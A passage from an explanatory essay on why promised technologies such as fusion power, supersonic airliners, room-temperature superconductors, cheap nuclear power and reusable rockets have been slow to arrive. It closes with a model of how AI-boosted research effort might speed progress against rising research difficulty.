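| Laser light reaching the target | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| X-rays absorbed by the capsule | 0.25 | about 13 |
| Heat in the fuel | 0.02 | about 160 |

All four gains describe the same experiment. The gain at the fuel shows that the reaction works, while the gain at the wall plug compares the fusion energy released with the electricity the whole facility used. Even the record yield of 8.6 megajoules was less than 3 percent of the electricity used.

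A power plant also has to turn heat into electricity, usually with a steam turbine that captures about 40 percent of it. For each unit of electricity that a plant uses to heat its fuel, it can sell

η₁η₂(Q + 1) − 1

units, where η₁ is the efficiency of the turbine, η₂ is the share of the electricity that reaches the target or plasma as heating, and Q is measured there. Wurzel and Hsu take η₂ to be about 0.7 for magnetic machines. With η₁ at 0.4, a plant with a Q of 2.6 would just power itself. At a Q of 10 it would use about a third of its own output, and at 20 about a sixth. Lasers in a future plant might be 10 percent efficient, in which case a Q of 24 would only cover the plant's own needs. Wurzel and Hsu suggest that practical power plants will need a gain of about 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers.

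NIF's lasers are less than 1 percent efficient, so a plant that used them would need a gain of roughly 370 just to power itself. The laboratory uses NIF mainly to study nuclear weapons and did not build its lasers for a power plant. In April, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons approved an upgrade that is also meant for weapons research (NNSA, 2026). The upgrade will add 20 percent to the laser energy and may raise yields to 30 megajoules or more (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*). A yield of 30 megajoules would be a gain of about 11, but it would still be less than a tenth of the electricity the lasers use.

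Making the lasers fire often enough is a separate problem. A laser plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power from capsules that each release 200 megajoules would need five shots a second, or 432,000 perfect capsules a day. NIF fires far less often and still wears out its optics. In February 2026 its director reported that increased damage had forced a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*).

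### Money and the 1976 plan

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of money, and they most often cite a 1976 plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration. It set out five possible budgets for magnetic fusion. The planners expected the most generous budget to deliver a demonstration power plant by 1990, and the slowest of the four growing budgets to deliver one by 2005. They thought the fifth budget, which stayed flat, would never lead to a power plant.

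Actual spending fell below even the flat budget. The US government spent about $330 million on magnetic fusion in 1978 and about $230 million in 1997, while consumer prices more than doubled. The later budget therefore bought less than half as much research. If a plan asks for much more money and gets less, its missed dates are weak evidence about the physics.

The dates might not have been achievable even with full funding. In 1976 the best triple product among the machines in the table was about 900 times too low for ignition. At the average pace of 1969–1995, closing the gap would have taken about 17 years, until 1993. A demonstration plant running in 1990 would have needed a finished design years earlier, when no tokamak had yet burned tritium. More money could have sped up the experiments, but the designers would still have had to build the plant before seeing most of the results.

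Well-funded machines also fell short of expectations. TFTR's designers hoped to break even, but its best gain was 0.28. NIF's scientists planned to achieve ignition by 2012 and took ten years longer. They had the lasers they had asked for, but their computer models had made the task look easier than it was. Lack of funding better explains why nobody built the next big tokamak in the 1990s than why these machines fell short.

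The forecast for a flat budget has proved more accurate than the 1990 date. Researchers needed a larger machine to test the physics of a self-heated plasma in a tokamak, and without that knowledge there was little reason to pay for a power plant.

Fusion companies raised $3.8 billion in private money in the first eight months of 2026, more than the $3.3 billion they raised in all of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). If lack of money was the main obstacle, several of these companies should make rapid progress over the next decade.

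### ITER's delays

ITER was meant to follow JET. The idea dates from a 1985 summit between the United States and the Soviet Union. The partners signed their agreement in 2006 and expected a first plasma in 2016. They later planned to begin using deuterium and tritium in 2035, but have since moved that date to 2039.

Some of the delay at ITER is political. The partners supply components instead of cash so that each country's industry gains experience, and parts from different continents have to fit together within millimetres. Manufacturing faults caused further delay. In 2022 engineers found that sections of the vacuum vessel had the wrong shape at their edges and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked, and they had to repair these parts before they could continue.

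These problems delayed ITER by years but gave no evidence about whether its plasma will work. They also show a drawback of relying on a single huge experiment, since research on every other question has to wait for the slowest component. ITER's designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, but the machine will not generate electricity.

### Materials, fuel and heat

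A working plasma would leave several engineering problems, which experiments have barely begun to test under real conditions.

The neutrons carry most of the energy to the wall, where a power plant would collect it as heat. They also make the metal radioactive, knock its atoms out of place and create small amounts of gas inside it, which can make it swell and turn brittle. In the steel nearest the plasma, they might knock each atom out of place about ten times a year. JET's experiments lasted seconds, so they could not show how a wall would hold up after years of this damage. No existing facility exposes large samples to fusion neutrons at the intensity of a power plant.

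Repairs would be slow because the wall sits deep inside the machine and people could not go near it. Mohamed Abdou, an emeritus professor at UCLA, warned that one failure in the plasma chamber could shut a plant down for months, according to TechSpot.

Tritium is scarce because half of it decays every 12.3 years. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, while the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms. Plants would therefore have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron.

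Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron to breed a replacement, which leaves little margin for lost neutrons. Some will hit steel or escape through the openings for heaters and instruments. Designers plan to make up the loss with beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons after absorbing one. If a plant still produced only 95 tritium nuclei for every 100 it burned, it would need almost three kilograms a year from elsewhere. A few such plants would soon exhaust the supply. So far, researchers have bred tritium only in the laboratory.

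Heat exhaust is a problem even though most of the energy leaves with the neutrons. In ITER, alpha particles would add 100 megawatts to the 50 megawatts from the heaters, and all of this heat has to leave at the plasma's edge. The magnetic field guides much of it onto narrow strips of metal. If 150 megawatts landed on three square metres, the load would be 50 megawatts per square metre, about five times what the best tungsten components can withstand for long. Operators can inject neon, which radiates much of the energy over the whole wall before it reaches the strips, but too much neon cools the plasma and weakens the fusion reaction. Researchers tested this at JET, whose heat load was much smaller than a power plant's.

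Solving these problems would not break any known law of physics. Lithium produces tritium, and metals survive some neutron damage. Nobody knows whether one design can breed enough tritium, survive its own neutrons and get rid of its heat at the same time. The solutions can conflict, since a thicker wall lasts longer but absorbs neutrons that the lithium needs to make tritium.

### Whether a fusion plant could compete

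Most of the cost of fusion electricity would come from building the plant, so cheap fuel would not guarantee a low price. Suppose a plant costs $8,000 per kilowatt and its owners have to pay 8 percent of that each year to lenders and investors. If the plant runs 85 percent of the time, these payments alone come to 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If repairs cut the running time to 50 percent, they come to 14.6 cents. The months of repairs that Abdou warns about would therefore also raise the price of electricity.

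A fusion plant that makes steam also needs the turbines, generators and cooling equipment of an ordinary power station, which would cost just as much even if the reactor were free. Nuclear fission plants use similar equipment and cheap fuel, and construction costs have been a problem for many of them.

Solar modules and batteries have become much cheaper over the past decade and will keep improving, so a fusion company planning for the 2040s has to beat the prices of that decade rather than today's. Fusion's best market may be cities and factories that need power on windless winter nights, when solar panels with a few hours of battery storage are of little use. Customers would pay more for power then than at noon, but only if the plant were reliable.

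Regulation has probably done little to delay fusion so far, since nobody has had a power plant to license. In 2023 American regulators chose to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than fission reactors, which should mean lighter rules. Low demand for new energy sources is harder to rule out as a cause. Governments lost interest in fusion when oil became cheap in the 1980s, and it is easy to cut funding for a technology that is expected to take decades to produce electricity.

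### SPARC and the ARC papers

The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, the tokamak most likely to settle the question of gain soon. SPARC should reach almost the same triple product as ITER with about a fifth of the confinement time, because its plasma would be four times as dense. Holding such a dense plasma at fusion temperatures takes very strong magnets, because the plasma's pressure is high. The pressure a magnetic field can exert rises with the square of its strength. Fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the density, so the same plasma at four times the density would produce 16 times as much power.

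ITER's designers chose their magnets before companies could make long lengths of the newer superconductors that SPARC uses. The limit that made ITER so big was therefore partly practical, and better materials have eased it. CFS argues in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) that SPARC's magnets were the main doubt about the machine and that the company has now tested 13 of the large ones.

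Shankland, who works for the company, writes that SPARC's design aims for a gain above 10, which leaves plenty of margin for reaching 1. He says operators could get there either by running the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with an ordinary plasma, or by using a weaker field and a calmer state called H-mode, in which the plasma holds its heat better.

Designers still rely on rules they can't fully explain. For example, researchers discovered H-mode in 1982, but for more than 40 years they could not reliably predict how much heating would trigger it. Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that Swiss physicists published a model in November that reliably predicts this threshold. SPARC's second route to break-even protects it if such predictions turn out wrong.

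Commonwealth Fusion Systems' chief executive said in August that its SPARC reactor was about 80 percent complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company says it has raised $4 billion, around a sixth of the lowest cost estimate for ITER (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). SPARC was due to start running within months, beginning with weak plasmas, but it will not generate electricity.

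Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to deliver electricity to the grid from a fusion power plant called ARC. In June, the company announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics in the *Journal of Plasma Physics* (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports that the company says the papers "confirm" that ARC would produce more electricity than it uses if built as planned. Outside researchers told Gibney that the predictions need to be checked against results from a working reactor, and that large engineering challenges remain.

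Caution about ARC is reasonable. Peer reviewers can check whether the calculations follow from what physicists know about plasmas, but that knowledge comes from tokamaks with a gain below 1. SPARC can provide some of the missing evidence within a few years. It can't show how ARC's walls and lithium would perform, because it will run in short pulses and will not breed its own fuel.

### Helion's retreat from its timetable

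Helion, a fusion company in Washington state, said in 2021 that its prototype, Polaris, could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. It later said that its first power plant would supply Microsoft by 2028. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company has since retreated from both goals.

Helion now says on its website that the plant will "begin initial operations" in 2028, but doesn't explain what that means. An executive told a conference this summer that the plant would certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts that year, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. Helion has also changed Polaris's goal from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more electricity than it made. The company said "net electricity" was a poorly defined term, though other fusion developers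 commonly use it. Its contract with Microsoft requires it to connect the plant to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but may not require it to supply any power by then.

Unlike a tokamak, Helion's design squeezes plasma in short magnetic pulses and recovers electricity directly as the plasma expands, without a steam turbine. In principle, this could allow a much lower gain. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that if a machine recovered 95 percent of the energy leaving the plasma and returned 90 percent of the electricity it reused, a Q of 0.5 would be enough to produce a surplus. If it recovered 60 percent, the same formula gives a loss.

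Helion also plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium, because nearly all the energy then comes out in charged particles. This fuel is much harder to burn. If nuclei and electrons are equally hot, breaking even requires a triple product of 2.2 × 10²², almost 50 times the figure for deuterium and tritium. Helion hopes to lower this requirement by keeping the nuclei much hotter than the electrons, which reduces the energy lost as radiation.

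Two physicists challenged these plans in 2026. Timothée Nicolas, who describes himself as a pessimist about fusion companies in general, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed wrong "by orders of magnitude". Karl Lackner found that the nuclei probably would not stay hot enough relative to the electrons in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electricity more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because Helion publishes less about its research than its rivals do.

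Helion is behind schedule, and if its critics are right, its design also has a physics problem. That problem would rule out Helion's design but would not affect tokamaks. The company's retreat is weak evidence about fusion in general, but a good reason to discount the dates that start-ups give while raising money.

TechSpot reports a slower timetable from Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. He is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s, but expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, which would put commercial reactors near mid-century. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds.

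### What physics permits and what remains untested

NIF's results show that the laws of physics allow controlled fusion to release more energy than the fuel receives. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) reports that the 2022 experiment showed "nothing fundamentally limiting gain" above 1 in the laboratory. Tokamaks have also used magnets to hold plasmas at the temperatures a reactor needs.

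No tokamak has yet shown how a plasma behaves when it mostly heats itself. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so they supply more than half of the heating only when the gain, Q, is above 5. At JET's record gain they supplied about 11 percent, and at a gain of 10 they would supply two-thirds. Operators would then have much less control over where the heat goes, and the alpha particles might create waves that push some of them out of the plasma. SPARC and ITER should be the first tokamaks to test this. If SPARC falls far short of its projected gain with its magnets and heaters working properly, that will greatly strengthen the case for a practical limit on tokamaks.

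A high energy gain would not resolve the questions of fuel, materials and cost. More money could help engineers test several wall designs and lithium systems at once, and a strong neutron source could let them test small samples faster than a reactor would. But finding out whether a complete wall lasts five years in a power plant will probably take about five years of operation.

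## Other promised technologies: supersonic flight, superconductors, nuclear power and reusable rockets

Fusion and solid-state batteries are late mainly because they are hard to engineer. Governments and companies also promised supersonic airliners, room-temperature superconductors, cheap nuclear power and reusable rockets. Physics constrains all four, but room-temperature superconductors are the only ones that might be physically impossible.

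### Supersonic passenger flight

In the 1960s American officials forecast a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, and only 14 entered airline service. Concorde cruised at twice the speed of sound and halved the flight time between New York and London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026).

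When an aircraft flies slower than sound, pressure waves travel ahead of it, so the air begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives. A supersonic aircraft outruns these waves, and they pile up into shock waves. Making shock waves takes energy, which creates resistance called wave drag. Thin wings and slender bodies reduce wave drag, but a wing that produces lift can't avoid it completely.

The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight an aircraft can hold up for each unit of drag. Dietrich Küchemann, who worked on the shape of Concorde's wing, gave a rule of thumb for the best ratio in cruise:

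4(M + 3) / M

where M is the Mach number. The ratio is about 18 for an ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85 and 10 at Mach 2. Concorde managed a little over 7. It also weighed about twice as much per seat as a Boeing 747, though its engines were unusually efficient at Mach 2, which made up part of the difference. It burned about 17 litres of fuel per seat for every 100 kilometres, compared with about 6 for an early 747 and less than 3 for the best long-haul aircraft today.

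Between London and New York, Concorde burned about 950 litres of fuel per seat, while a new subsonic aircraft burns about 145. If fuel costs 70 cents a litre, fuel for the supersonic seat costs about $560 more. Some business travellers would pay that to save three hours, but most tourists would not. Wave drag therefore keeps the market small, which raises fares further because manufacturers have to spread development costs over few aircraft.

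The shock waves also reach the ground as a loud boom all along the route. Maharishi (2026) reports in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* that the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 after surveys found that people were worried about the noise. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, but it can't fully explain Concorde's failure, because airlines bought very few even though Concorde could fly at full speed across the Atlantic.

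The Federal Aviation Administration proposed noise standards for supersonic aircraft in June as a step towards lifting the US ban (Revell, 2026, *'Lightning speed'*). The government wants to settle the noise threshold by mid-2027 (King, 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to end the ban (Tech Times, 2026, *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban*).

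NASA's X-59 has a long, thin nose that should keep its shock waves from merging, so that people below hear a thump instead of a boom. It made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 in its first year, according to *NASA X-59 Reaches Mach 1.53 in First Year of Flight Testing* (Comoglio, 2026). Tests of the noise are still to come. The X-59 carries only a pilot, and a quieter boom would not reduce fuel use.

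The American company Boom has tried another way to deal with the noise. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that Boom's small XB-1 test aircraft achieved "Mach cutoff". Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, which bends the shock waves upwards, and if the aircraft flies slowly enough they never reach the ground. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature, which is typically about 217 kelvin at cruising height and 288 kelvin at ground level, so in still air the method works up to about √(288/217), or Mach 1.15. That is a third faster than an ordinary airliner but far slower than Concorde.

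Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is behind schedule. The chief executive of United Airlines said in October that the 2029 target was "not going to happen" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Boom did not fire the prototype core of its engine until November (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026). The company also plans to use the core in 42-megawatt turbines for data centres, which could pay for some of the development even if few airlines want the aircraft.

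### Room-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below its critical temperature. For decades, superconductors had to be cooled with liquid helium. In 1987 physicists reported a ceramic that worked at 93 kelvin, warm enough to be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper, and many people expected loss-free power lines and levitating trains to follow.

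Most of the records in the table come from Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. The 2025 result is from Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, and the 2015 result is from Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*. One gigapascal (GPa) is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure.

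| Year | Material | Critical temperature, kelvin | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 | Atmospheric |
| 1974 | Niobium–germanium | 23.2 | Atmospheric |
| 1987 | Yttrium–barium copper oxide | 93 | Atmospheric |
| 1993 | Mercury-based copper oxide | 133 | Atmospheric |
| 1994 | Mercury-based copper oxide | 164 | 31 GPa |
| 2015 | Hydrogen sulphide | 203 | 150 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 260 | 190 GPa |
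| 2025 | Lanthanum–scandium hydride | 298 | 260 GPa |
| 2026 | Mercury-based copper oxide, after release from high pressure | 151 | Atmospheric |

A superconductor that works at 298 kelvin (25°C) exists, but nobody could build a power line from it because the compound begins to break down below 194 GPa. Song and colleagues squeezed tiny samples of it between diamonds. They measured zero resistance and found that magnetic fields lowered the critical temperature, as expected in a superconductor. The samples were too small to test reliably whether they expelled a magnetic field, the other hallmark of superconductivity.

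Pressure helps because of how conventional superconductors work. Vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, which can then move without resistance. Hydrogen atoms are the lightest and vibrate fastest, so they can bind electrons at higher temperatures, but it usually takes enormous pressure to force enough hydrogen into a metal with the right structure. A standard formula for the critical temperature is

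T = (ω / 1.2) × exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))]

where ω is the average vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, λ the strength with which vibrations bind electrons, and μ the effect of the electrons' repulsion. With ω at 1,800 kelvin, λ at 2 and μ at 0.1, the formula gives about 260 kelvin, close to freezing point.

Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, calculated ω and λ for more than 20,000 metals and found none that came close to having both values. Faster vibrations raise ω but lower λ. Their best candidates, two hydrides of lithium with silver or gold, would superconduct at about 110 to 115 kelvin by the method they trust more, but both are unstable at ordinary pressure. They conclude that a conventional superconductor at room temperature and atmospheric pressure is "extremely unlikely", although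 no fundamental law rules it out.

That conclusion doesn't cover the copper oxides, unconventional superconductors that physicists have no agreed theory to explain. Physicists have proposed several general upper limits on the temperature at which materials can superconduct, but Hofmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *Heuristic bounds on superconductivity and how to exceed them*, constructed theoretical models that exceed each of them. *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* (2024) argues that the constants of nature put the limit somewhere between 100 and 1,000 kelvin, a range that includes room temperature. *The path to room-temperature superconductivity*, a peer-reviewed perspective by specialists, also argues that no physical law rules it out. The obstacles it identifies are the difficulty of predicting which materials chemists can make and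 of controlling those materials once made.

In the 1960s and 1970s, physicists believed that conventional superconductors would not work above 30 to 40 kelvin. That limit has held up well for these materials at ordinary pressure, where Gao and colleagues give the current record as 39 kelvin. Copper oxides, which superconduct by a different mechanism, exceeded the limit. Someone extending the trend from 1911 to 1974 would have expected a record of about 29 kelvin by 1993, but the record that year was 133 kelvin.

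The atmospheric-pressure record then stood for 33 years. Deng and colleagues broke it by squeezing the 1993 material, cooling it to 4.2 kelvin and suddenly releasing the pressure, which trapped the material in its high-pressure state. The state is fragile, since warming one sample to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 to 143 kelvin. Another sample seemed to superconduct at 172 kelvin, but the team could not repeat the result.

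Several discredited claims made room-temperature superconductivity seem closer than it was. Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his co-authors reported superconductivity at 288 kelvin under extreme pressure in 2020, and at 294 kelvin and only 1 GPa in 2023. *Nature* retracted both papers. A university investigation found that Dias had fabricated and falsified data, according to The Hindu. He has denied misconduct, Science News reported. Journals had retracted five of his papers by June 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper* (2024).

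In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that a lead compound called LK-99 superconducted at about 400 kelvin and ordinary pressure, and released a video of a piece partly floating over a magnet. Habamahoro and colleagues followed the recipe and reproduced the sudden drop in resistance, but the resistance never fell to zero. Copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples, showed a sudden drop at the same temperature when tested on its own, because its crystal structure changes at that temperature. A version of LK-99 without the impurity hardly conducted electricity.

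The copper-oxide superconductors that raised hopes in 1987 disappointed the power industry, but they may turn out to matter for fusion. Copper oxides are brittle, and manufacturers needed decades to learn how to make long, flexible tapes from them. SPARC's magnets depend on such tapes.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1974 the commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country had just over 100 that year.

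Splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much heat as burning about 2,700 tonnes of coal. But a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off about 200 megawatts just after shutdown, enough to melt its fuel if the cooling fails. Every country has to pay for reliable cooling, but the total cost of a reactor varies greatly between countries, as these approximate figures show.

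| Reactors | Construction | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2013–2024 | $15,700, with financing |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007–2024 | €8,100, without financing |
| Barakah, United Arab Emirates (built by South Korea) | 2012–2024 | $4,400, with financing |
| Recent reactors in South Korea | 5–10 years each | $2,000–3,000, without financing |
| Recent reactors in China | 5–7 years each | $2,500–3,000, without financing |

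If investors need a return of 8 percent a year and a plant runs 90 percent of the time, repaying the cost of Vogtle adds about 16 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. A Chinese reactor adds 3 to 4 cents, even after raising its construction cost by a fifth to cover interest during construction. Lower wages explain part of the gap, and state-owned companies may not report every cost. But French engineers helped to build two reactors of the Flamanville type at Taishan in China, and work on the first began two years after Flamanville and finished six years earlier.

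Regulation is the most common explanation for the high American costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had to meet new safety rules, and typically cost 2.8 times as much as those finished earlier. In South Korea, costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. Critics pointed out that the Korean figures came from the industry, and that leaving out interest, as the study did, hides the cost of delays.

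The accident can't be the whole explanation, because American costs had been rising for about a decade before it. Utilities ordered many different designs, often started building before the designs were finished, and paid high interest during construction in the 1970s. France avoided much of this by having one state utility build long series of nearly identical reactors. Its costs still rose, from about €1,070 per kilowatt for the first plant to €2,060 for one of the last, according to the national audit office.

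France then started no new reactors between 1991 and 2007. By the time it began building at Flamanville, many experienced welders and engineers had retired, and inspectors later found faulty welds that took years to repair. South Korea and China kept building, so the same suppliers and workers could go from one reactor to the next. Experience, standard designs and stable rules tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one saves. But the comparison shows that neither physics nor the basic technology made nuclear power expensive.

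### Reusable rockets

Airlines would go bankrupt if they threw away an aircraft after each flight, but for most of the space age rocket companies did just that. The reason begins with the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, u the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the rocket's mass with propellant and m₁ its mass without. Reaching a low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3.3 kilometres per second, m₀/m₁ has to be e^(9.4/3.3), or about 17. Propellant would then make up 94 percent of the rocket's mass, leaving 6 percent for tanks, engines and cargo. Dropping empty stages helps, but legs, heat protection and propellant for landing all reduce the cargo a rocket can carry.

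NASA promised in the early 1970s that the Space Shuttle would make launches cheap by flying dozens of times a year. It flew 135 times in 30 years. Between flights, technicians had to inspect more than 20,000 heat-resistant tiles and overhaul the engines, so reuse saved little money. Many engineers concluded that reusable rockets would never be economical.

SpaceX landed the first stage of a Falcon 9 in 2015 and flew one again in 2017. It has since used single boosters more than 30 times. Harry Jones of NASA (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, gives these figures for putting a kilogram into low orbit:

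| Launcher | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | $54,500 |
| Average launch, 1970–2000 | $18,500 |
| Falcon 9, 2018 list price | $2,720 |

The 20-fold drop in cost per kilogram from the Shuttle to the Falcon 9 exaggerates the effect of reuse. The Shuttle also carried astronauts, and its figure includes development costs. The Falcon 9 figure is the usual price divided by the payload of a rocket that doesn't save fuel for landing. With a more realistic payload of 17.5 tonnes, it is about $3,500 per kilogram. SpaceX also achieved most of the price cut before it reused anything, by making most of its parts itself and building a simple rocket in large numbers.

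A rough calculation shows why the sceptics had a case. Suppose the first stage accounts for 60 percent of a rocket's cost, refurbishing it costs 10 percent, and landing it reduces the payload by 30 percent. If a stage flies n times, the cost per kilogram compared with a throwaway rocket is

(0.4 + 0.6/n + 0.1) / 0.7

Reusing a rocket raises the cost by 14 percent after two flights, breaks even after three, and saves 20 percent after ten. At a few launches a year, such savings would hardly pay for developing the system. SpaceX made reuse worthwhile by launching thousands of its own Starlink internet satellites, cutting refurbishment costs, and setting prices well above its costs.

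The rocket equation has not changed since 1903. Reusable rockets advanced partly for technical reasons, since better computers and engines that could restart and throttle made precise landings possible. But the Shuttle's main fault was the labour it required between flights, and engineers who cited its cost as proof against reuse were generalising from a single design.

### Neural networks

Researchers made a similar mistake about neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early one, the perceptron, in 1958, and newspapers reported that it would eventually walk and talk. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single adjustable layer could not perform some simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two switches is on.

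The proof was correct, but adding another layer to the network removes the problem. By 1986 researchers had a practical way to train multilayer networks, but not enough data or computing power to get impressive results. Most of the field preferred other methods until 2012, when AlexNet, a network whose central ideas were more than 25 years old, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up.

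### What lists of failed promises leave out

In 2005, neural networks and reusable rockets would have fitted well on a list of technologies that never live up to their promise. They are missing from today's lists because they have since succeeded. Video calls also succeeded eventually. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair but failed to sell it, and for decades people cited it as a typical wrong prediction.

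Suppose that people in 1970 promised 100 technologies, and that each one still missing has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any year. By 1990, 54 would be missing. Another 32 would arrive by 2020, leaving 22, each with the same 3 percent chance every year. A list of unkept promises drawn up in 2020 would contain only those 22, which would make it look as if late technologies never arrive, even though most of those missing in 1990 had arrived.

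Real technologies differ, so a long delay does give some evidence about whether a technology is possible. If half of the 100 were impossible and the rest had a 3 percent chance, 50 of the 61 still missing in 2020 would be impossible ones. The list alone doesn't show which of these two cases is true, so the cause of each delay matters.

People have forgotten many failures, such as the nuclear-powered bomber, which the US government cancelled in 1961 after spending about $1 billion on it. Histories of successful inventions leave these failures out, which makes persistence look more rewarding than it is.

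### How past forecasts have fared

Scoring every item on a list written in advance avoids both biases. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) did this for 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. A panel of experts judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computers and communications about 80 percent had, but in every other field the share was below half. Albright attributed the difference to the steady, long-lasting fall in the cost of computing, which forecasters could extrapolate.

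Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found the same pattern in forecasts from the 1990s of military technology in 2020. Overall accuracy was quite high, but forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment. In both studies, judges had to decide whether loosely worded predictions came true, and generous judges would raise the scores. Such generosity should affect all fields alike, so the gap between fields is more reliable than the overall scores.

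Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion. Experts were relatively good at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were better at predicting when.

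## Whether AI can offset the rising difficulty of research

In Bloom and his co-authors' model, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising, and AI could supply the extra effort. If technologies stall because each advance takes more work than the last, AI that multiplies the work done should end many of the stalls. It would help much less where a technology has reached a physical limit, or where progress depends on experiments that take years.

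### What ten times the effort would do

For computer chips, β, which measures how quickly research gets harder as a technology improves, is about 0.19. Research productivity therefore halves each time the number of transistors on a chip rises about 35-fold. If research effort suddenly changes and then stays constant, after t years the number of transistors will have multiplied by

(1 + βgkt)^(1/β)

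where g is the growth rate before the change (35 percent a year) and k is the multiple by which effort changed. With k at 1, a 35-fold gain takes about 15 years. With ten times the effort, it takes about a year and a half. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, as in the check by Bloom and his co-authors, ten times the effort counts as only 5.6 times and the wait is about two and a half years.

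A single increase in research effort speeds up growth only temporarily. With ten times the effort, the number of transistors per chip would at first grow ten times faster, but growth would return to its old rate after about 13 years. By then each chip would have 140,000 times as many transistors. Neighbouring transistors on the densest chips are now roughly 50 nanometres apart, so on a flat chip of the same size they would have to be 0.13 nanometres apart, which is less than the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. The formula does not account for physical limits, which would stop the growth long before this point.

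Slow experiments might limit progress even sooner. A batch of advanced chips takes about three months to pass through a factory, so engineers could run only about six trial batches in a row in a year and a half. They would have to learn far more from each batch than they do now.

The whole economy has a β of about 3.4, so the same increase would achieve less. TFP growth would jump from 1.3 to 13 percent a year and fall back to 1.3 percent after about 20 years. TFP would have doubled by then, whereas it would have risen by about a fifth if effort had stayed constant. To keep growth high for longer, AI would have to keep increasing research effort faster than research got harder.

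### Machines that already improve machines

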